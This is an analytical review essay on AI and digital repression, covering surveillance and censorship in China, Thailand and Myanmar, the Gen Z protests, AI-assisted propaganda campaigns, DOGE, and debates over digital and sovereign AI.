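Anastasopoulos and Lian are right about the arithmetic, but they go too far in arguing that better AI can only move the trade-off around. At 99.99% accuracy, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to about 100, and a more careful second check could clear many of those. Police would still have to set a threshold, but they could tolerate the remaining errors. Some errors also matter more than others. A censor loses almost nothing by wrongly deleting a joke, but when police wrongly arrest an engineer, the engineer's colleagues and family notice. The objection is therefore much stronger against predictive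 policing than against censorship.

Law does not settle whether AI has made control cheaper. He cites an estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan (about $198.5 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and he hopes that a slowing economy will strain the security apparatus. The estimate covers public security in general and predates today's language models, so it is a poor measure of what censorship costs now.

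Companies also bear much of the cost, because Chinese law makes platforms police their own users. Ryan and colleagues found that entry-level reviewers most commonly earned 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance now sell AI censorship tools to smaller firms, which makes compliance cheaper for them. These figures don't give a total cost, but censorship is probably one of the cheaper parts of Chinese policing and is unlikely to start a budget crisis.

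### How Thailand finds exiled dissidents

In November 2019 plainclothes Thai police seized Tor Nimol, an exiled Cambodian activist, and his wife at a Bangkok mall. They drove the couple around for two hours and then handed them to Cambodian officials, although Nimol had a UN refugee card that was supposed to protect him. Sombatpoonsiri (2026), in *Inside the Swap Mart*, treats the case as part of what Human Rights Watch called a "swap mart", in which Thailand helps other governments silence exiled critics and those governments target Thai dissidents in return. Feldstein's book described attacks on Thai exiles abroad, while Sombatpoonsiri looks at the targeting of foreign exiles in Thailand.

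She began with 219 incidents of transnational repression in Thailand that Freedom House recorded between 2014 and 2024. After counting each victim once and excluding mass deportations and detentions of people who may not have been activists, mainly Uyghurs, she had 81 cases. Of these, 42 targeted Cambodians, and at least 31 involved people who had or were seeking UN refugee status. Only six were assaults or assassinations. Thai authorities mostly arrested or deported people, often on ordinary immigration grounds.

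The largest group of cases, 26, occurred in 2024, after an elected civilian government had taken over. That number is a little misleading because all seven Russians in the data belong to one rock band, Bi-2, which police arrested on tour for lacking work permits. Counting the band as one case lowers the 2024 total to 20.

Sombatpoonsiri wants to know how the police located people who were shopping, visiting a hospital or walking home. She suggests three pathways:

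- Cameras. Greater Bangkok had about 65,000 CCTV cameras in 2025. Police may have used footage to learn a target's routine, perhaps including Nimol's.
- Intercepted communications. About a week before Cambodia's prime minister visited in February 2024, police went directly to the apartments of several Cambodian activists. One of them suspected that the police had tapped his phone or traced his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.
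- Social media monitoring. In December 2023 a pro-government Thai outlet reposted pictures of Cambodian dissidents at a workshop in Bangkok. Cambodian parties urged Thailand to act, and later that month police broke up another workshop and arrested ten people.

All three pathways are inferences. Sombatpoonsiri acknowledges that proof would require firsthand accounts from victims and the authorities, and that informants might explain some of the arrests. She still thinks cameras best explain the speed and precision of the arrests. But ten of the cases took place at Buddhist temples where Cambodian dissidents were known to gather, and one informant in the congregation would have been enough. The social media pathway has the best evidence, since the posts, lobbying and arrests followed one another within a month.

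None of these pathways requires AI. An officer can watch recorded footage, an internet company can look up an address, and a government supporter can share a photograph. Facial recognition would make it much easier to follow someone across thousands of cameras, but Sombatpoonsiri offers no evidence that the Thai police used it on these exiles.

The uncertainty affects which policies would help. Sombatpoonsiri wants governments to treat exports of surveillance technology to states like Thailand as a contribution to transnational repression. But if informants found most of the exiles, restricting those exports would protect few people. She also proposes rapidly resettling exiles who face return, which would help them however the police tracked them down.

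### Who controls the internet providers

Poetranto (2026), in *The Architecture of Digital Repression*, examines internet service providers, the companies that connect users to the internet and can therefore block, slow or record their traffic. She explains repression in terms of who owns these companies and what the law requires them to do.

In China, state-owned companies built and still run most of the network. Foreign investors have had more freedom to enter the market since 2024, but new providers must use the state's infrastructure and obey its censorship rules to get a permit. Russia's internet developed largely under private ownership, so the government took control by passing laws, mostly after 2012. Providers must pay for surveillance equipment that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, controls. Since 2021 they have also had to use a national version of the internet's address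 book, so the government can make a website unreachable or send its visitors elsewhere.

After Myanmar's coup in 2021, the military ordered providers to install interception technology and hand over user data. Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar left in 2022 and sold their businesses to buyers with links to the military. The country had at least 85 internet shutdowns in 2024.

Poetranto concludes from China and Russia that early choices about infrastructure shape how a state can control the internet later. Myanmar is a partial exception, because its new rulers needed only about two years to get two foreign providers transferred to friendlier owners.

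Poetranto's argument does not involve AI, but her cases suggest where it could matter. A model can analyse only the traffic that someone has collected, and governments collect it through the providers. Law cites leaked documents on exported Chinese systems in which AI flags suspicious users and traffic for human analysts to review. Cheap AI of this kind becomes useful to a poor state once its government controls the networks. Myanmar's generals gained that control by giving the providers orders and changing their owners. Feldstein and Joshi list Myanmar among the countries where repression has intensified, but its shutdowns are an old method that does not need AI.

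### Hungary and the Gen Z protests

Feldstein and Joshi argue that the same technologies help people organize against their rulers. In Hungary, they write, exposure of official corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped unseat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office. They don't mention an AI tool in any of these cases. Journalists and campaigners can expose corruption with ordinary phones and websites, and by this point "the same technologies" seems to mean digital technology in general.

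*Gen Z Protests Across Asia Offer a Delicate but Renewed Democratic Order* (Khilji, 2026) gives the collection's fuller account of the protests. In Nepal, hashtags such as #NepoBaby drew attention to the luxurious lives of politicians' children. On 4 September 2025 the government suspended 26 social media platforms. Nineteen people died on the first day of protests, when police opened fire. Larger crowds came out the next day, and Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli soon resigned. Young people then used the chat app Discord to debate and vote for an interim prime minister, the former chief justice Sushila Karki.

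Social media clearly played a large part here, from spreading the grievance to choosing Oli's replacement. Khilji doesn't mention AI. The platforms use it to decide what people see, so it may have helped the hashtags spread, but that is very different from activists having AI tools of their own.

Zahid (2026) writes in *Signals from the Street*, for the Asia Democracy Network, that specific national crises triggered the protests, while digital networks helped shape their message. Bangladesh's 2024 uprising began over a quota that reserved 30% of sought-after jobs for descendants of independence fighters. Security forces killed up to 1,400 demonstrators, and Khilji thinks the crackdown hastened the government's collapse. In Nepal, social media mattered partly because the government's ban on it was itself a grievance.

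Khilji concludes that governments are wrong to think they can survive by increasing digital repression. The governments of Nepal and Bangladesh did fall, but Indonesia's president stayed in office after police arrested thousands of protesters and he agreed to cut lawmakers' housing allowances. Iran had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, and millions still took to the streets in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

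Successful protests also didn't guarantee election victories. The party that Bangladesh's student leaders founded won only six of the 30 seats it contested in February 2026, and an established party returned to power. Nepal's voters broke more clearly with the established parties in March, when Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old former rapper, led his party to a sweeping victory.

Sombatpoonsiri (2025) warned in *The Promises and Pitfalls of the Social Media–Fueled Gen-Z Protests Across Asia* that online activism strengthens movements but also exposes activists. A hostile outlet exposed the Cambodian dissidents in Bangkok by spreading pictures of their workshop. Somebody had to notice those pictures and pass them on, but AI can now search public posts for faces and names with little human effort. The openness that helped protesters gather in 2025 may therefore be more dangerous for them in the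 future.

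## Generative AI, democratic governments and digital sovereignty

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, was still new to most people when the network published its second collection in November 2023. In the introduction, Feldstein wrote that generative AI models had "tremendous power to shape discourse" and would give authoritarian governments new tools for propaganda and surveillance. A month earlier, in his article *The Consequences of Generative AI for Democracy, Governance and War* (2023) in the journal *Survival*, he had treated the potential impact as enormous but acknowledged that few hard facts supported the speculation.

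The collection's forecast has no date or size, so it is hard to prove wrong. A fairer test is whether propagandists reach or persuade more people with AI than they did without it.

### Propaganda since 2023

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) notes that campaigners in the 2024 elections used AI to fake events less than researchers had expected. Its main finding, drawn from interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, is that propagandists were using AI in more ways than journalists and fact-checkers had been looking for. One method, "AIPasta", rewords the same message many times so that the copies look like the opinions of different people. Another tailors messages to narrow audiences. Neither requires a forged video, so a low count of deepfakes doesn't show that AI made little difference.

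*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the focus on AI distracts from bigger threats to elections, such as attempts to stop people voting.

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence campaigns. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its investigators found people adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that fits this pattern well. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russians ran a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Its local employees, who apparently believed the work was genuine, wrote much of what it published.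 The Russians mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but mostly they used it for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior.

Some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists, whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles. The Iranians also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention. In both campaigns, someone useful, such as an editor or a local researcher, had first trusted the material that spread. AI can make a fake journalist's emails more fluent, but an editor still has to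 accept the article.

This evidence has limits. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and in 2025 it caught a probable Russian operation using them to write video prompts for use elsewhere. Operatives who report to a boss also have good reason to exaggerate their success, and a published article may not have changed any reader's mind. Feldstein was right that generative AI would give propagandists new tools, but these campaigns don't show that it has tremendous power over public debate.

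Sombatpoonsiri's essay in Feldstein's 2025 collection helps explain why local people matter so much. She objects to the common picture of foreign states imposing propaganda on a passive population, and finds three reasons why people in Southeast Asia spread foreign narratives:

- Money. Online trolls in the Philippines reportedly earn about $515 to $1,715 a month, and a pro-China post that goes viral can bring in $20 to $70.
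- Domestic politics. Supporters of Duterte promoted China's position because he was moving the Philippines away from the United States. In Thailand, supporters of the establishment accused the opposition Move Forward party of taking CIA money.
- Shared resentment of the West. Many Malaysians and Indonesians already regarded Western governments as hypocritical, especially over Gaza, and were receptive to Russia's account of the war in Ukraine.

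People may also help without knowing whom they are helping, as the employees in Latin America apparently did. Generative AI should make it cheaper to supply all of these people with material, but it doesn't create the grievances or elections that make them want it.

Thailand also shows how little propaganda can achieve. Despite the CIA story, Move Forward won the largest share of the vote in 2023. The Constitutional Court then stopped the party by dissolving it. That is close to the argument of *Don't Panic Yet*, because the court order was more effective than the propaganda.

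In the same collection, Jonathan Corpus Ong and Dean Jackson report that many activists in developing countries would rather investigate who pays for disinformation than do the fact-checking that foreign donors prefer to fund. If Sombatpoonsiri is right about the money, the activists' preference makes sense, because a fact-check corrects only one post and the troll's employer can order another, which AI makes even cheaper to produce.

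### DOGE and the remaking of Twitter

Feldstein and McKenzie Carrier's essay in the collection is about AI inside a democratic government. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order at the start of his second term, and Elon Musk directed its work. Feldstein and Carrier argue that Musk was repeating what he had done to Twitter, which he bought in 2022 and renamed X.

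Musk's approach to the federal workforce closely resembled his approach at Twitter. He laid off nearly 80% of Twitter's 7,500 employees and warned the rest in an email titled "A Fork in the Road". Federal workers later received an email with the same title, encouraging them to resign. They also had to answer, in five bullet points, nearly the same question Musk had asked Twitter's chief executive: "What did you get done this week?" At X, he replaced much of the human review of posts with automated systems, and enforcement against hateful speech fell. Feldstein and Carrier expected a similar second phase in government, with software replacing the dismissed staff.

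But Musk owned Twitter, and nobody could overrule him. DOGE depended on the president's authority and was subject to the courts, one of which blocked its access to Social Security data. The comparison is also a poor guide to the effects of AI, because mass dismissals accompanied the new tools in both cases. X weakened its rules on hateful speech and fired the people who enforced them, so the fall in enforcement can't all be due to bad software.

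Much of the damage that Feldstein and Carrier describe came from dismissals and presidential orders, which did not require AI. Trump froze trillions of dollars in grants and loans and fired thousands of workers, including inspectors general. The Social Security Administration lost over 12% of its staff, after which callers waited for hours and its website kept crashing.

AI played a smaller part, mostly in sorting documents. Treasury workers reportedly used it to block grant proposals that mentioned diversity, and the Army used a tool called CamoGPT to find similar language in its materials. In the most consequential example, DOGE staff at the Department of Education reportedly asked an AI system to flag "inefficiencies" in the department's reports and put the results into proposals for cuts. The system may have influenced which programs lost money, but Musk's team had already decided to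 cut. Feldstein and Carrier quote a former Pentagon official who said of DOGE, "They're not really using AI", which is awkward for an essay about the dangers of governing with it.

Their best evidence of AI being used against dissent comes mainly from outside DOGE. Under Secretary of State Marco Rubio's "Catch and Revoke" program, officials used AI to examine student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support of Hamas. If the aim was to deter political speech, this meets Feldstein's definition of digital repression. Supervisors at the Environmental Protection Agency also reportedly heard that DOGE would search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. Such a search would meet the definition too.

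Feldstein and Carrier thought there was "little question that the initiative will continue" without Musk. He left the government at the end of May 2025, and that November the director of the federal personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized entity. Feldstein and Carrier were wrong about the organization, although some of its staff stayed on in other government jobs. Their broader warning, that leaders elsewhere could copy DOGE's method, doesn't depend on its survival.

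### Three meanings of digital sovereignty

"Digital solidarity is out. Tech sovereignty is in," Feldstein wrote in introducing the 2025 collection. But people use "digital sovereignty" for at least three different things:

- Control by the state over what happens online in its territory. China's leaders mean this when they claim a right to choose their own way of managing the internet.
- Independence from foreign suppliers of networks, data storage and AI.
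- Citizens' control of their own data. Arindrajit Basu, writing in the 2023 collection, gives the example of Māori groups in New Zealand who use the language of sovereignty to reclaim their data.

Lillian Nalwoga, a Ugandan technology researcher, reports in the 2025 collection that Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, was operating legally in 18 African countries. Only 38% of people on the continent use the internet, and Starlink can reach villages that cables don't.

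African states have kept some control through licences. South Africa requires foreign telecom companies to give historically disadvantaged groups 30% ownership of their local operations, which Starlink has not done. Kenya dropped its 30% local ownership rule in August 2023, a month after Starlink launched there. Zimbabwe's regulator gave sole rights to distribute Starlink to a firm whose owner is close to the presidency.

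None of this makes the countries independent of Starlink. In Nalwoga's most worrying example, Ukrainian forces asked Musk to switch on coverage in Crimea for a planned operation against the Russians, and he refused, citing the risk of escalation. An African government could face a similar refusal, but the alternative may be to depend on another foreign supplier. Senegal halted Starlink's deployment in 2021 and moved government data to a national centre that China had funded, without making clear what access the Chinese would have.

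Citizens may gain little from either kind of sovereignty. Nine of the 16 African countries with active Starlink subscriptions restrict the export of certain data, and Nalwoga thinks the company is ignoring these rules. If it complied, American agencies would have a harder time getting users' data but the users' own police would have an easier time, which could well be worse for a Zimbabwean dissident.

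### Sovereignty as a cover for repression

This is the main objection to digital sovereignty, and the network's members take it seriously. Iginio Gagliardone of the University of the Witwatersrand points out in Feldstein's 2023 collection that long-serving rulers such as Paul Biya in Cameroon and Yoweri Museveni in Uganda have mostly asserted sovereignty over the internet by shutting it down.

Basu accepts that governments abuse the term "digital sovereignty" but wants to keep it. He argues that if it were dropped, large states and American technology companies would keep their power, and weaker countries would lose a way to challenge them. Former colonies used the language of sovereignty to claim their natural resources. He proposes asking whether a government invokes sovereignty to reduce an imbalance of power or to entrench one, and he insists that human rights must limit sovereignty.

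Basu's question works well for an internet shutdown, but some measures both reduce reliance on foreign companies and strengthen censorship. Poetranto's essay on Indonesia in the 2025 collection describes one. Indonesians could get around some government blocks by using Google's DNS service, which looks up the network addresses of websites, instead of their internet provider's. As in Russia, the government told providers to use a national service. It justified this as a way to stop pornography, although the blocked sites included political criticism and LGBTQ pages. The change reduces Indonesia's reliance on an American company and closes a way around censorship. In 2024 researchers found two providers' networks redirecting users to the national service, while most providers still blocked sites however they saw fit.

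The objection therefore applies to independence as well as to state control. Myanmar under the generals also ended up with fewer foreign internet providers, and this did not make people there freer. Sovereignty is much safer where a court can stop the government from misusing what it controls. Basu mentions the need for such a court, but many of the governments most eager to use the term "sovereignty" don't have one.

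### Pooling resources and managing dependence

Gagliardone proposes "networked sovereignty", in which African states would share data, infrastructure and talent across borders. He borrows the idea from the historian Achille Mbembe, who describes precolonial Africa as a place where networks mattered more than borders. A modern precedent is One Network, which the telecom company Celtel launched in 2006. It let customers in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda call across borders at local rates, ten years before the European Union ended roaming charges. But few companies or governments followed, and Gagliardone concedes that the idea has been more aspirational than practical.

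His two case studies in the 2025 collection support it unevenly. In South Africa, a 2021 draft policy proposed to keep data generated in the country under national control. The final version three years later dropped most of this, after reported opposition from technology companies. Gagliardone notes that a strict policy might have driven the companies to Kenya, Nigeria or Egypt. This is a good argument for networked sovereignty, since companies couldn't play these countries against each other if they all had the same rules.

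In Kenya, by contrast, a national court applied its own law to a foreign company, which is a fairly traditional form of sovereignty. Meta had outsourced content moderation to a firm called Sama, where some workers reportedly earned as little as $1.50 an hour to review traumatic material. The court ruled that Meta was their "true employer", so it could not escape responsibility by outsourcing.

Governments have meanwhile spent heavily on their own AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Joshi (2026) concludes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that neither India nor the United Arab Emirates can achieve full independence. India has its own language models, including Sarvam, which is meant to support 22 national languages, but American firms supplied all 38,000 of the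 specialized chips in its national computing facility. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024 and still relies on the United States for chips and advanced models.

Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", which means building some capacity at home and spreading the remaining dependence among partners. She cites as a model a February 2026 deal in which the Emirati company G42 agreed to establish a supercomputer in India with American chips and under Indian data rules. India gains computing power and keeps legal control of the data, but it is doubtful that the deal makes India less dependent. G42 reportedly plans to own and operate such facilities, so India would add an Emirati dependence to its American one. As Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains, a partner country may decide how to use an AI system while the chips, models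 and cloud services it depends on remain under American control.

*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) offers a way to judge such deals. Belli considers a country sovereign if it can still make important choices, such as switching suppliers or imposing conditions on them. That requires systems that work together (interoperability), technology that others can inspect and adapt (openness), and people with the skills to do so. He would ask whether a "sovereign" project increases the country's ability to choose, reduces its dependence on one supplier, and stays open without creating new weaknesses. He calls projects that fail this test "sovereignty-washing".

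These questions are useful, and the Indian deal gets a mixed result. It gives India another source of computing power, but the benefit depends on how easily researchers could move their work elsewhere. Belli is less helpful on priorities. He lists eight areas where a country needs capacity, from data and energy to education, but a poor government can't invest in all of them. His questions also concern the choices of states, so an autocracy could satisfy them with an open, well-designed system that it uses to monitor its critics.

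### Digital solidarity and China's AI diplomacy

The Biden administration responded to dependence differently in May 2024, when it adopted "digital solidarity", a policy of cooperating with countries that respect rights in their use of technology. Basu defends the policy in Feldstein's 2025 collection because it didn't require partners to share the whole American vision of the internet. He argues that developing countries choose technology on price, quality and need, so the United States should offer them cheaper products that also protect rights. His argument fits what officials told Feldstein about why they bought Chinese surveillance equipment.

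A product that proves the point is harder to find. Basu's example is O-RAN, a non-proprietary system for mobile networks that American diplomats promoted as an alternative to Huawei, but he admits that some experts think it has not reduced Chinese companies' market share. Solidarity may win goodwill, but Basu's own account of how these countries buy implies that they would not choose an inferior network because of it.

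The Trump administration dropped the policy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance stressed American leadership and warned countries against working with authoritarian governments. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that this retreat from cooperation has given Beijing an opening. China used to seek influence mainly by exporting equipment, and now it also tries to shape international rules. China and Zambia co-chair a group on AI training and development, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

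Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new organization, but The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* reports that 29 countries, including Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia, became founding signatories on 16 July. His larger point, that these countries take what is useful from each power without adopting its ideology, may well still hold. Joining an organization that offers training and infrastructure doesn't commit Indonesia to China's view of free speech, and Indonesia's own censorship began independently of the organization.

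Feldstein's latest book, *Bytes and Bullets* (2026), examines the problem of private suppliers in war. He argues that the spread of private technology weakens American control over it. Musk's decision about Crimea fits this argument, since a businessman settled a military question that a government would normally decide. The UAE is a counterexample. After Washington restricted exports to it in 2023 because of its ties to Chinese technology firms, it cut back on Chinese technology and moved closer to American companies. The argument is probably stronger for technology that many companies can sell than for advanced chips, which few can make.
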